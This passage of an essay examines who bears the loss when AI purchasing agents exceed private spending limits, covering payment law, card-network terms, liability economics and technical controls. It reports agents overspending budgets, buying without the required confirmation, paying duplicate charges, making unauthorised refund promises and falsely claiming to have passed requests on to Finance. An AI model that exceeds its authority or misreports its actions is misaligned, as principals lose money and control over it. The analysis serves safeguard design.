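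Regulation E probably already makes customers liable when their agent merely overspends, so the new terms matter little to them. The terms matter more to a customer whose agent was hacked. Federal law does not let banks contract out of consumers' rights under Regulation E, so a clause like Citi's probably cannot make a customer pay for a transfer that the regulation treats as unauthorised. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* reported that regulators were examining whether such policies are unfair.

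### US business transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every US state has adopted, governs most business transfers, such as wires. Suppose a design firm lets its agent pay up to $300 for a camera, and the agent wires the shop $900.

Under section 4A-202, a payment order binds the firm if the firm authorised it or agency law makes the firm responsible for it. But the bank rarely needs to show either, because banks and business customers normally agree on a security procedure, such as a code combined with a registered device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the order counts as the firm's own "whether or not authorized". A judge decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable, based partly on the size and frequency of the firm's usual payments.

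The firm can still avoid the loss under section 4A-203 if it proves that the order did not come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who got in through its own systems. This protects a firm if a thief broke into the bank, but doesn't help if the firm's own agent used the correct code.

Article 4A can help a company with a private limit if the company gives that limit to its bank in writing. To rely on its security procedure, the bank must also have complied with any written agreement or instruction from the customer that restricts which orders it may accept. If the design firm had instructed its bank in writing to reject payments over $300 from the agent's login, and the bank had reasonable time to act, the bank could not rely on the security procedure after sending $900. A $300 limit written only in the agent's prompt would not give the firm a claim against the bank.

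Without such an instruction, the firm loses $900 as soon as the bank sends the wire, and there is no chargeback. To recover the money, the firm has to return the camera or sue the shop. The shop doesn't have to prove anything to the bank, but in court it would have to justify keeping the money, which again raises the question of whether the contract binds the firm.

### The UK and the EU

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has the same basic test. EU negotiators agreed on a replacement in November 2025, but PSD2 remained in force in 2026.

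Neither text mentions apparent authority, and both date from before AI shopping agents. Suppose the shopper is in Leeds, the limit is £300 and the agent spends £900 using saved card details. The shopper will say they consented only to £300. The bank will say the shopper agreed that anyone using the card details with their permission would be treated as giving their consent. The shopper's argument fits the wording better, because the consent has to be the payer's, but ordinary agency law may let the agent give it for them. The UK Treasury has consulted on agents' payments. According to Chargeflow, the consultation closed on 6 October 2026 and the Treasury had published no response by mid-November.

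The bank must prove that the payment was authenticated and correctly recorded, and its record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the shopper consented. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must generally refund it by the end of the next business day. But the shopper may have to bear the whole loss if they were grossly negligent with their security details, and a bank could argue that typing a banking password into an unapproved agent was gross negligence.

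Many purchases won't raise this problem, because UK and EU rules require two independent checks, such as a phone and a fingerprint, for most online payments. EU technical standards tie the approval to a particular amount and payee, so an agent with approval for a €300 payment can't use it for €900. A shopper who approves €900 on their phone without reading the screen has consented to €900. An honest shopper does not bear the loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank skipped a check it should have required. Under PSD2, a shop that refused to accept the check must compensate the shopper's bank.

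Some agents may avoid repeated checks by having the shop take the payment under an earlier authorisation. Under both sets of rules, the payer can then get a refund even of an authorised payment, if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the payment was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. The payer has eight weeks to ask for it. A shopper who authorised "a camera, up to £300" and paid £900 seems to fit these conditions well. The bank will probably answer that the agent agreed to an exact price at the checkout, but that answer is weak if the shopper authorised only a range. I expect this refund right to matter more than the argument about consent.

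In the Leeds example, the shopper initially loses £900, which the bank may have to refund. The bank will try to recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, and the shop will need to show that the payment passed the required checks.

### What the card networks promise

American Express has promised to cover some of these losses. Its page *The next generation of commerce* describes Agent Purchase Protection, which will protect eligible US credit cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error. The page places this protection in "the future", and American Express has yet to release the full terms. In November 2026, Kiplinger described American Express as the only card provider offering such protection.

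The camera purchase looks like a clear case for American Express's protection, which covers purchases that deviate from what the cardholder authorised and can include the full price and other reasonable charges. The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent the company the cardholder's authenticated purchase intent, a verified record of what they asked for. The cardholder must also start a return first, where one is possible. A request for "a camera for at most $300" is easy to check, but American Express might refuse a claim over a request for a "really nice" camera because nobody can verify whether the agent got it wrong.

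For now, the promise may cover few actual overspends. The first product to use the company's agent tools is ChatGPT Wallet, whose users check the final cart and confirm each purchase (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*). A shopper who confirms a $900 camera has authorised that purchase. The protection would be worth much more for agents that buy without asking. The published terms don't specify whether American Express will absorb the cost or recover it from the shop or the agent provider.

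By contrast, according to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The same part of the rules requires the agent to buy only within the cardholder's criteria. An agent that spends $900 when the cardholder's limit is $300 therefore breaks Visa's rules, but the cardholder is still responsible for the payment. Visa can remove the provider from its programme, but that does not refund the cardholder.

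Visa's rule will probably mainly help shops answer a cardholder who claims "I did not authorise this". It does not settle who ultimately pays, because it sets no procedure for disputes about agents and a card network's rules cannot take away a cardholder's rights under Regulation Z.

### Sending the camera back or keeping it

Returning the purchase is often the simplest remedy, and the shopper does not have to prove anything about the agent's authority. Consumers in the UK and EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days. American consumers have no general right to do so and depend on the shop's policy. If the shop accepts returns but charges $40 for postage and restocking, the amount in dispute falls from $900 to $40.

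A shopper who keeps the camera weakens every other claim. If the shopper knows what the agent paid and uses the camera anyway, that may ratify the purchase and make the contract binding even if the agent had no authority. Keeping the camera also makes it harder to dispute the charge with the bank, because Regulation Z and Regulation E both require that the consumer received no benefit. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* treats this as a separate requirement from the lack of authority. A shopper who keeps using the camera while disputing the charge will probably not meet it.

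Opening the box should not prevent a shopper from recovering the money if they didn't yet know that the agent had paid $900 for the camera, because a person generally cannot ratify a purchase without knowing the important facts about it. Once they learn the price, perhaps from a card statement, they should stop using the camera, tell the shop and offer to send it back. A service may be impossible to return. If the agent books a $900 hotel room and the shopper discovers the price at checkout, they have already had the benefit of the stay.

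### Claiming against the agent provider

Neither the shopper nor the shop caused the overspend in the camera example. At the November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the panel also discussed two other concerns: a bank can see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, and an agent might get more access to a bank account than the purchase needs.

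The attorney's view is attractive in the camera case, where the shopper set a clear limit and the provider's software ignored it, but it would be harder to apply to a shopper who asked for "a good camera" and disliked the price. The attorney is also describing what the law should do. Chargeflow notes that agent platforms have no chargeback liability under the card networks' rules. Under the terms for ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds and chargebacks unless the law requires it to. A shopper who wants the provider to pay must therefore bring their own claim.

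PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which lists contract, negligence and product liability among the possible routes. Contract is the most direct. If the provider promised that its agent would respect a spending limit, buying a $900 camera above that limit breaks the promise, but many providers promise far less in their terms. Negligence and product liability are difficult because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses under either, and the loss from an unwanted camera purchase is purely financial.

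California's AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that built, altered or deployed an AI system from blaming the software for the damage. The shopper must still prove that the provider is liable.

The claim also covers only the shopper's net loss, not the full price of the camera. If the shopper gets a refund and pays $40 to return the camera, they have lost $40. If the shop refuses a return and the camera sells second-hand for $650, they have lost $250. A shopper who doesn't try to return or resell it may recover less, because people are legally expected to take reasonable steps to limit their losses.

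Providers' contracts often cap even that amount. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, limited its total liability to $100 or the customer's fees for the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. A customer who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover up to $240 of the $250, and one on a free plan up to $100.

A cap based on fees does far more damage to a business. If the packaging company pays £200 a month for its purchasing agent, it could recover at most £2,400, a year's fees, even if it is left with £18,000 of boxes it cannot use. The cap usually covers all claims together, so a second bad order may not increase the amount the company can recover. Companies with bargaining power can negotiate better terms. Goodwin observes that large merchants can shift the risk of disputed purchases to an agent platform by contract, and that smaller ones are less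 likely to be able to. The same is presumably true of companies that buy with agents.

Liability caps do not always hold. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that an agreement between a provider and a business does not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a firm that controlled the agent in practice. UK and EU law also lets courts disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts. A provider might also choose to offer more than its contract requires. FBT Gibbons suggests that some platforms may accept a limited amount of liability for their agents' errors to win customers' trust.

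The claimant still has to prove what happened, and the provider holds most of the evidence. The important records are the instruction the shopper gave, the limits in force when the agent paid, and the steps the agent took before choosing a $900 camera. FBT Gibbons warns that settings from days or weeks earlier may not show what the user wanted at the time of the purchase. A shopper who has only a $900 receipt will struggle to show that they gave the agent a figure of $300, so it is worth saving the conversation with the agent before cancelling the account.

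## Working out who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Payment rules and liability caps often leave the loss from a bad order with whoever is out of pocket when the dispute begins. Many economists who study law would put the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If that party expects to pay for bad orders, it has a reason to prevent them.

### A model of mistaken orders

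In *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2004), the economist Eric Rasmusen applied this idea to human agents who make contracts their principals don't want. In his model, a principal wants to buy goods that are worth Vp to it and cost the counterparty less, Vt, to produce. Buying through an agent is cheaper than dealing directly, but the agent sometimes orders the wrong goods. These are worth X less to the principal, which cannot resell them for more than that reduced value.

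Suppose the right packaging is worth £20,000 to the company and costs the supplier £15,000 to make. A correct order leaves them £5,000 better off together, and the price determines how they split that gain. If the agent instead orders boxes in an awkward size, worth only £12,000 to the company, X is £8,000 (£20,000 minus £12,000), and the two are together £3,000 worse off than if they had made no deal. X is usually smaller than the invoice. It can be zero when an agent exceeds a cap, because the company may still be glad to have the goods.

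The probability of a mistake is f(cp, ct), where cp is what the principal spends on care and ct is what the counterparty spends. Extra care by either makes a mistake less likely, though each additional pound achieves less than the one before. If using the agent costs ca, the parties' combined gain is on average:

(Vp − Vt) − f(cp, ct) × X − ca − cp − ct

The formula doesn't include who pays for a mistake, because a payment from one party to the other leaves the total unchanged. The legal rule matters because it affects how much care each party takes and whether the principal uses an agent. A principal can choose a good agent, instruct it clearly and check its work. The counterparty has fewer options, but it is present when the agent places the order, so it can notice an odd request or contact the principal.

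### Why the simple rules don't work

If an agent's mistakes always bind the principal, the counterparty has no reason to take care, so the packaging supplier would ship £180,000 of boxes as readily as £18,000. If mistakes never bind the principal, the principal has no reason to pay for a spending cap, because it can refuse any order it doesn't want.

Splitting the loss gives each party too little reason to take care, even if it sounds fairer. Suppose each bears half, and the company could prevent £150 of expected losses by spending £100 on extra checks. The checks are worthwhile, but they would save the company only £75, so it won't do them. A supplier that could do the same checks for £100 wouldn't do them either. A party that bears half the loss stops spending once another £1 prevents less than £2 of loss, although more spending is worthwhile until another £1 prevents only £1.

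Rasmusen draws on Bengt Holmström's work on teams, which implies that sharing the loss works only if the rule punishes both parties or depends on how careful each one was. A court could make the company and the supplier each bear the whole loss, one of them by paying a fine. Both would then be careful, but neither would want to bring a mistake to court. Negligence law already makes liability depend on care, but a court would have to work out how much care each party took and how much was worth taking.

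Parties can often replace a bad legal rule with a better contract term, but here the agent whose mistakes are the problem also negotiates the contract. Regular trading partners can have their human managers agree on terms in advance, but a buyer and seller who deal once, through an agent, cannot.

Rasmusen therefore falls back on putting the whole loss on the least-cost avoider. He admits this is not entirely satisfactory, because the other party then has less reason to take care. But judges and juries can apply the rule, and it usually puts the loss on the party most people would blame.

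### When the counterparty should bear the loss

The principal can usually prevent the loss most cheaply, because it can test an agent once and then use it for many orders, while each supplier would have to run its own test. In *Butler v Maples* (1869), a principal had told his agent to buy cotton at an average of 30 cents a pound. The agent paid 40 cents, and most of the cotton burned before it reached a boat. The US Supreme Court made the principal pay because it was impractical for the seller to stop and ask about the agent's instructions.

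Inquiries about an agent's authority also burden the principal. In a 1989 case about a $250,000 bank loan to Antigua's ambassador to the United Nations, one judge remarked that foreign governments would not appreciate American vendors asking what their ambassadors were allowed to buy.

Rasmusen would put the loss on the counterparty in four situations:

- **It could easily have checked.** A principal tells a seller that his agent may buy sheep once the price of wool abroad reaches a certain level. The agent lies about the price, and the seller doesn't look it up.
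- **It could see that something was wrong with the agent.** The agent is drunk, and the seller knows it.
- **It colluded with the agent.** Staying out of the scheme would have cost it almost nothing.
- **The terms were obviously bad for the principal.** An agent offers $700 for a $400 refrigerator to get it slightly sooner. At $450 the principal should pay, because the seller could not easily tell that anything was wrong.

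*Mussey v Beecher* (1849), a case about a spending cap, fits this scheme less well. A shop owner let his agent buy up to $2,000 of books. The agent exceeded the limit, then ordered more from another seller and falsely told him there was still room. The court ruled for the shop owner. Rasmusen compares this to the example about the price of wool, but the bookseller couldn't look up what the agent had bought elsewhere. The case seems closer to another of his examples, in which a principal tells a seller that his agent may come to buy one sheep. The agent has already bought one from someone else, but the second purchase still binds the principal.

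The second sheep is the better comparison for an AI agent with a monthly budget, because a supplier that knows the agent may spend £10,000 a month still can't tell how much is left.

### An illustrative example with 1,000 orders

The figures in this example are invented, and real error rates depend on the agent and the task. A deployer's AI agent places 1,000 orders a year, and 1% of them breach a private limit. Each breach causes a £2,000 loss, so the annual loss is £20,000 if nobody acts to prevent it.

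| Precaution | Annual cost | Breaches stopped | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 0% | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Deployer enforces a cap | £1,000 | 90% | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| Counterparty checks each order by phone, at £5 a call | £5,000 | 95% | £1,000 | £6,000 |
| Counterparty's software sends an automated query, at 1p an order | £10 | 95% | £1,000 | £1,010 |

If the counterparty can check the agent's limits only by phone, the deployer is the least-cost avoider, even though its cap stops fewer breaches than the checks would. If the counterparty can use an automated query, it becomes the least-cost avoider, provided each check costs less than £2. At £2, 1,000 checks plus the £1,000 loss they fail to prevent come to £3,000, the same total cost as the cap.

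On the same figures, a supplier should phone about a suspicious order even when the deployer has a cap. With the cap in place, only one order in 1,000 is a breach, so a £5 call about an ordinary order prevents £1.90 of loss on average. If an order looks odd enough to have a 1% chance of being a breach, the call prevents £19. A call is worth making whenever the chance of a breach is above about 1 in 380. The rule that suspicious facts put a counterparty on inquiry makes a similar distinction between ordinary and suspicious orders, though it sets no numerical threshold.

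Using both the cap and the query would cost £1,110 in total, assuming they fail independently. That is £100 more than the query alone, so in this example only the counterparty should take care. But if each breach cost £2,500, using both would be cheaper. Choosing a single least-cost avoider is a simplification, because it may be best for both parties to take precautions.

The supplier can make the 1p query only if the deployer has made the limit checkable. Otherwise, the supplier has to phone the company. A counterparty should therefore have a duty to check only when it can check the limit. A deployer that provides no way of checking should remain the least-cost avoider, because only the deployer could have made the cheap query available. Providing the check will also cost the deployer something, but in this example the query remains cheaper than the cap if that cost is below £1,990 a year.

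The supplier usually doesn't know whether the company spent £1,000 on a cap or nothing. *Least Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2004) shows that such ignorance can undermine the approach of placing the loss on the least-cost avoider. If neither party can see the other's costs, neither can predict which of them a court will call the least-cost avoider. Each party's precautions also reduce the other's risk of liability, so both spend too little on them. The article is about accidents, and it shows that regulation solves the problem.

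A clear default rule for AI agents might make the deployer bear the loss from a breached limit unless it had offered a working check that the supplier failed to use. Both parties would know before the order who would bear the loss, and the supplier would still have to query orders that were obviously wrong.

### When the agent cannot pay

Rasmusen assumes that the agent is too poor to pay for the mistake or has fled, so software's lack of money doesn't require changing the model. Software does change how a principal can take care. Private instructions tell a human agent what to do and let the principal punish disobedience. A principal can't punish software, whose failures, as Kolt points out, often come from incompetence rather than bad motives. A deployer has to rely instead on caps, testing and its choice of provider.

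The model also leaves out the agent provider, which may be able to prevent mistakes more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose a £100,000 fix would halve the breaches for 1,000 companies like the one in the example. Each company would save £10,000 a year, and together they would save £10 million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a party with no exposure to a loss will underinvest in preventing it. A provider whose contract limits its liability to a year's fees has very little exposure.

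*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes making the provider primarily responsible when its agent exceeds the permitted scope, and suggests that high-risk providers might need insurance or a bond. This is a sensible way to divide the loss between provider and deployer once the deployer has paid the supplier.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents eventually post cryptocurrency as collateral for the damage they cause. The supplier could then collect from the collateral, but whoever funded it would bear the loss.

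A deployer might try to avoid paying by arguing that it did not control or foresee what its agent did. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out this gap in accountability. Kolt relays a warning that if liability depends on how much control operators exercise, they can escape it by not controlling their agents. The least-cost approach removes that incentive because it considers what control the deployer could have had and at what cost.

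### Identical mistakes and sellers who exploit them

Copies of one AI agent may all make the same mistake, unlike human buyers, whose mistakes vary. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that these shared errors do not average out across the economy. In the example, an average of ten breaches a year could mean none for nine years and then 100 in a week, at a cost of £200,000. A small deployer might go bankrupt, leaving its suppliers with the loss whatever the legal rule.

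Shared faults also make some checks less useful. If the supplier's sales agent runs on the same model as the company's purchasing agent, it may make the same mistake and accept a bad order. A cap that compares two numbers outside the model avoids this problem. The provider is better placed than any single supplier to notice a shared fault, because it might see 40 customers order the same wrong part in one morning, while each supplier sees only one ordinary order.

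Rasmusen's model assumes that the counterparty's effort makes mistakes less likely, but a dishonest seller might put effort into causing them. Hadfield and Koh suggest that some AI agents may do well by strategically exploiting others. Suppose a seller discovers wording that raises an agent's breach rate from 1% to 5%. The annual loss rises to £100,000, and even a cap that stops 90% of breaches leaves a loss of £10,000. The seller could prevent the extra breaches at no cost by not using the wording, so it should bear the loss.

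Small overcharges are harder to deal with. A seller that discovers an agent will always pay $450 for a $400 refrigerator could make an extra $50,000 on 1,000 sales without charging an absurd price. If it charges everyone $450, it has done nothing wrong. But if it shows the higher price only to agents with a known fault, a court should look at the sales as a whole, not at whether each price was plausible.

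### Merchants too small to run the checks

A shop may need expensive software to make a 1p query. Suppose the software costs £500 a year and a small shop takes 20 orders a year from AI agents. At the example's error rate, the expected loss on those orders is £400, so the software isn't worth buying. A deployer's cap protects the shop at no extra cost, because the same cap applies wherever the agent buys.

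The shop should therefore have a duty to check only if its existing checkout or payment service can do so at little extra cost. Otherwise, a rule designed around large retailers would make small ones pay for mistakes they could not sensibly have prevented. Small retailers already have a similar problem with chargebacks. FinTech Weekly expects small businesses to be the first to absorb the cost if AI agents lead to more disputed purchases, but this is a prediction from the payments industry and it gives no figures.

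### Objections to using cost as the measure

Courts rarely have figures like those in the table. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Professor Rizzo's argument that efficiency is an impossible goal for accident law, partly because judges cannot reliably identify who could have avoided the loss more cheaply. He prefers strict liability because it is more certain. His argument is a good reason not to make judges calculate the costs in every dispute, but a weaker objection to using rough costs to choose a general rule. A judge could then apply that rule by asking whether the deployer offered a working check.

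Making the least-cost avoider pay can also discourage useful activity. Rasmusen compares liability for agents' mistakes to a tax on hiring them, and says that courts should consider this effect as well as who could prevent the mistake. Uncertainty about liability may already have a similar effect. In Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026), Courtney Robinson, of the financial data company Akoya, named liability as one of the unsolved questions holding back purchases by AI agents.

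Other critics think cost is the wrong thing to measure. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* acknowledges that the principle can clash with intuitions about fault, for example when it requires a household to move away from a polluting factory. *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence* argues that in a liberal, rights-based society, common-law disputes should turn on the parties' rights to corrective justice, which means putting right a wrong one party did to the other. On that view, an honest supplier shouldn't lose its money just because it could have run a cheap check.

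Keating (2018) points out in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* that the law often uses standards of precaution other than cost-benefit analysis. But he is writing about harmful risks, and weighing costs is much easier to justify when the harm is a £2,000 commercial loss than when it is an injury.

People also have an interest in not being bound by contracts they did not choose. Rasmusen discusses Randy Barnett's objection that efficiency does not explain why anyone is obliged to keep a contract. Barnett argues that the obligation comes from a person's outward consent to transfer their rights. The company never privately agreed to spend £18,000, but it consented outwardly by giving the agent a trade account and letting it place orders. Paula Dalley, whom Kolt quotes, likewise argues that a principal who chooses to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences.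 Asking who consented therefore often leads to the same result as asking who could have prevented the loss most cheaply.

Comparing costs and requiring consent can lead to different results if the company never deployed the agent. Suppose a fraudster creates an agent in the packaging company's name and uses it to order from a supplier that has never dealt with the company. Even if the company could have detected the fraud more cheaply than the supplier, it should not owe the price, because it did nothing to lead the supplier to believe that the agent was acting for it. Comparing costs is a good way to decide which of two parties should bear a loss when both helped bring about the deal, but it cannot replace consent altogether.

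The company may become liable if it learns of the fraud and does nothing. Under estoppel, a person who could easily have corrected a misunderstanding may have to compensate someone who relied on it. In *Metropolitan Club v Hopper* (1927), a club's secretary ordered supplies, without the club's authority, for a restaurant company in its building. The club had to pay because it had regularly received copies of the bills and ignored them. A company that ignores emailed order confirmations is in much the same position. According to Rasmusen, estoppel compensates the counterparty only for losses that the silence caused, not for its expected profit. If the packaging supplier spent £15,000 making and shipping useless boxes after the company ignored its confirmation, the supplier could recover up to £15,000, but not the £18,000 price.

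## Setting an agent's limits and enforcing them

To avoid a dispute over an £18,000 order, a company can try to stop its agent from placing one. It could put the £10,000 limit in the agent's prompt, in the tools the agent uses, in a service that approves its spending, or in the card or token it pays with. It could also have a person approve large orders. These options differ in how reliably they stop an order over the limit and in what the supplier notices when they do, which matters because a supplier that notices something odd has a reason to ask questions.

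### In the prompt

The easiest way to set a limit is to write "never spend more than £10,000 an order" in the agent's instructions. Instructions can cover anything words can describe, including prices, warranties and credit terms, but they work only if the model follows them. The supplier sees a buyer that bargains or walks away if the model obeys the limit, and an ordinary order if it doesn't.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models break such an instruction. Nine models bargained with one another over the prices of 50 products, which included cars, electronics and homes. Each buyer was told to accept only deals within its budget, which ranged from 80% of the seller's cost to 120% of the retail price. GPT-4o-mini agreed to pay more than its budget 0.36% of the time, OpenAI's o3 2.73%, and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B 11.76%. Models overspent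 only when the budget was below the retail price, which is when a buyer needs the instruction.

Newer models have surpassed those figures. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 current models a wallet of digital dollars and 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Seven of the models passed all 27 tasks that centred on a budget. The three best, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, failed only one task each and made no payment or budget errors.

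The study is limited because the researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway the models used, the budgets were small, and each model tried each task only once. A model that made no errors in 80 tasks could still have a true error rate of about 4%. Still, for a company using one of the best models, relying on a plain budget instruction is much less risky than it was in 2025.

Models have more trouble when they must work out the total themselves. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, with and without extended reasoning, on putting together baskets of goods with coupons and delivery fees. The baskets met the budget in 53.6% to 87.3% of tasks, though some budgets also had a minimum, so spending too little could count as a miss. GPT-5.5 met the budget in 86.3% of tasks with reasoning and 61.9% without it, which suggests that many failures were mistakes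 in planning or arithmetic. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), however, staying within a budget after vouchers was one of the easier demands for the seven models tested.

A model can also waste money while staying within its budget. In tests by Chen and colleagues, some sellers asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, and the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine, although it had passed every budget task. In one of these cases, Sonnet paid twice for the same filing but spent only 1.3 cents of its 2.4-cent budget, so a budget check would not have flagged the second payment.

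Overcharging can stay within a budget in the same way. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), all 18 models that ran simulated shops sent some of their purchasing money to fraudulent suppliers. Some of these suppliers inflated their prices but stayed within the range honest suppliers charged. The best models may have improved on this too, since GPT-6 Astra fell for none of the 127 traps it met in the payment tasks.

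Models do not always act on what they have worked out. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) tested 16 models on a simulated purchasing job. The models often diagnosed a problem correctly in writing but then failed to change their later purchases. Only three did better on average than a fixed buying rule. If a company can express a limit as a fixed rule, it should not leave that limit to the model's judgment.

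### In the tools and the payment system

Singapore's government gives companies much the same advice. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's infocomm and media regulator, recommends limits that software enforces over limits that depend on a prompt. For example, a company should make a tool unavailable to an agent instead of telling the agent not to use it. The ministry's launch notice, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. But a court might well consult it when deciding what a careful deployer would have done.

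The packaging company could give its agent an ordering tool that rejects any total above £10,000. Rejected orders would never leave the company, so the supplier would not see them. But the agent may have another way to order, such as an email account it can use to write to the supplier. An agent that operates a web browser is even harder to confine because, as IMDA points out, it can do anything a person can do in a browser.

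A spending service stands between the agent and the seller, and the agent must ask it for each payment. *APEX* (2026) describes one for agents that buy access to online services. Before each payment, the service adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent that day. If the total would exceed the daily budget, it refuses and issues no payment token. In symbols, if cᵢ is the cost of each request it accepts and B is the budget, it ensures that

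Σ cᵢ ≤ B

This works regardless of the model's reasoning about the purchase. It doesn't stop a repeat charge that fits within the budget, or a payment by another route.

The limit can also be built into the means of payment, such as a card with a £10,000 ceiling or a token that works only once. In APEX, a second attempt to use the same token fails. That stops a seller from charging the token again, but it wouldn't stop an agent from requesting a new token and buying the same thing again.

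A company can set a much tighter cap if it sets one for each job. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the bank transfer at the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware that the agent cannot override blocks anything outside the agent's authority.

When a payment cap blocks a charge, the supplier sees a refused payment, often without a useful explanation. Cards fail for many reasons, so the supplier can infer little from one refusal. But if an £18,000 charge fails and the agent then asks for an invoice or offers two payments of £9,000, the supplier has good reason to contact the company, and a weaker case if it ships without asking. The supplier gets no such warning from a limit in the agent's prompt.

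### Asking a person first

A person can catch mistakes that no fixed rule covers, such as a £12,000 order for a box size the company no longer uses. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and suggests users might require it for purchases above a certain amount. It also warns that a contract or sale may be hard to reverse because it creates further obligations.

An approval requirement doesn't cover orders below its threshold, and it works badly if the threshold is so low that people stop reading the requests. IMDA recommends tracking how often approvers reject a request and how quickly they respond. A manager who approves 200 orders in a row, each within three seconds, probably isn't reading them.

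Whether an agent asks for approval should not depend on the model either. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app notified him of a $31.43 charge. He had logged Operator in to grocery sites, which gave it access to the cards saved there.

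Operator bought eggs that Fowler had only asked it to find. He had set no budget for it to exceed. OpenAI said Operator should have asked him to confirm the purchase and had fallen short of its safeguards. This single anecdote about a preview product can't show how often such failures happen. But a card that required Fowler's approval for every charge would have prevented this one, whatever Operator did.

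Software can take the approval decision away from the model. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for building agents, the model can request an approval, but only a function supplied by the application can grant it. IMDA likewise prefers approvals that the system enforces, since a model may "forget" an instruction to ask. IMDA also recommends that the system refuse by default when nobody is available to approve.

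The approval must also come from someone entitled to give it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an employee tells the agent that Finance approved a refund on a call that morning, though nobody has recorded the approval. The company's handbook requires a recorded approval, so the agent should not confirm the refund. IMDA suggests that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. Under that rule, a warehouse manager who may spend £5,000 could not set the agent's limit at £10,000.

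Companies also need to make sure that any required approval comes before the agent accepts a quote. If a manager reviews only payments, the agent may already have accepted the supplier's £18,000 quote, and refusing to pay could put the company in breach of contract. While an order is awaiting the manager's approval, the supplier should see a message saying so.

### Promises that need no payment

Suppose the company's payment controls reliably block any payment above £10,000 that hasn't been approved. Its agent then emails the supplier and agrees to buy 100,000 boxes a year at 40p each, on 60 days' credit. That commits the company to £40,000, but the agent hasn't asked to pay anything yet, so the spending service has no payment to block. If the supplier invoices monthly, each bill will be about £3,333, so the cap won't block those payments either.

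A selling agent can do similar damage. If it extends a warranty from one year to five, the company pays nothing until a product breaks. If it lets a customer pay after 90 days instead of 30, no money moves when it agrees. A sale at too low a price even brings money in. The agent that ran Anthropic's small shop sold items at a loss, and a cap on its spending would not have stopped those sales.

Agents readily reach agreements of this kind. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models negotiated over how much a buyer would order and what it would pay, and they reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 simulated negotiations. These agreements captured most of the available gains from trade, so the high rate is not a fault in itself, but it means that a company can't count on its agent to leave many negotiations without committing to something.

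The benchmark by Sadon and colleagues comes closer to testing unauthorised promises. They ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks in simulated companies, with access to business software such as Salesforce and Zendesk. The models could read the companies' records, but a gateway blocked and recorded every attempt to change anything. Reviewers classed 93 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer as containing a promise that no record supported, and every model made at least one such promise. In one task, the agent could offer a small goodwill credit, but a customer demanded a far larger refund, which required approval that Finance had not given.

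GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol committed no violations in their 18 runs on refunds and orders. Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of 18, though these could include promises as well as false statements, such as claiming to have passed a request to Finance. The same model refused every repeat charge in the payment tests, so a company can't infer from an agent's good record on payments that it will be careful about what it tells customers.

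The gateway in this experiment blocked the agents' replies as well as their refunds, so no promise could have reached a customer. A real company would probably block an unauthorised refund but let the reply through, because a support agent that cannot reply is little use. The customer would then have a written promise of a refund that the company's software had blocked.

Reliance therefore matters most when the private limits are on what an agent can promise. Cheong and colleagues note that agents can lead others to rely on them by issuing confirmations, placing holds and making representations. When a card payment fails, the supplier usually finds out before it ships. When an agent makes a promise it has no authority to make, no failed payment warns the supplier, which might buy cardboard, turn away another customer and wait 60 days for its money before it learns that the limit existed.

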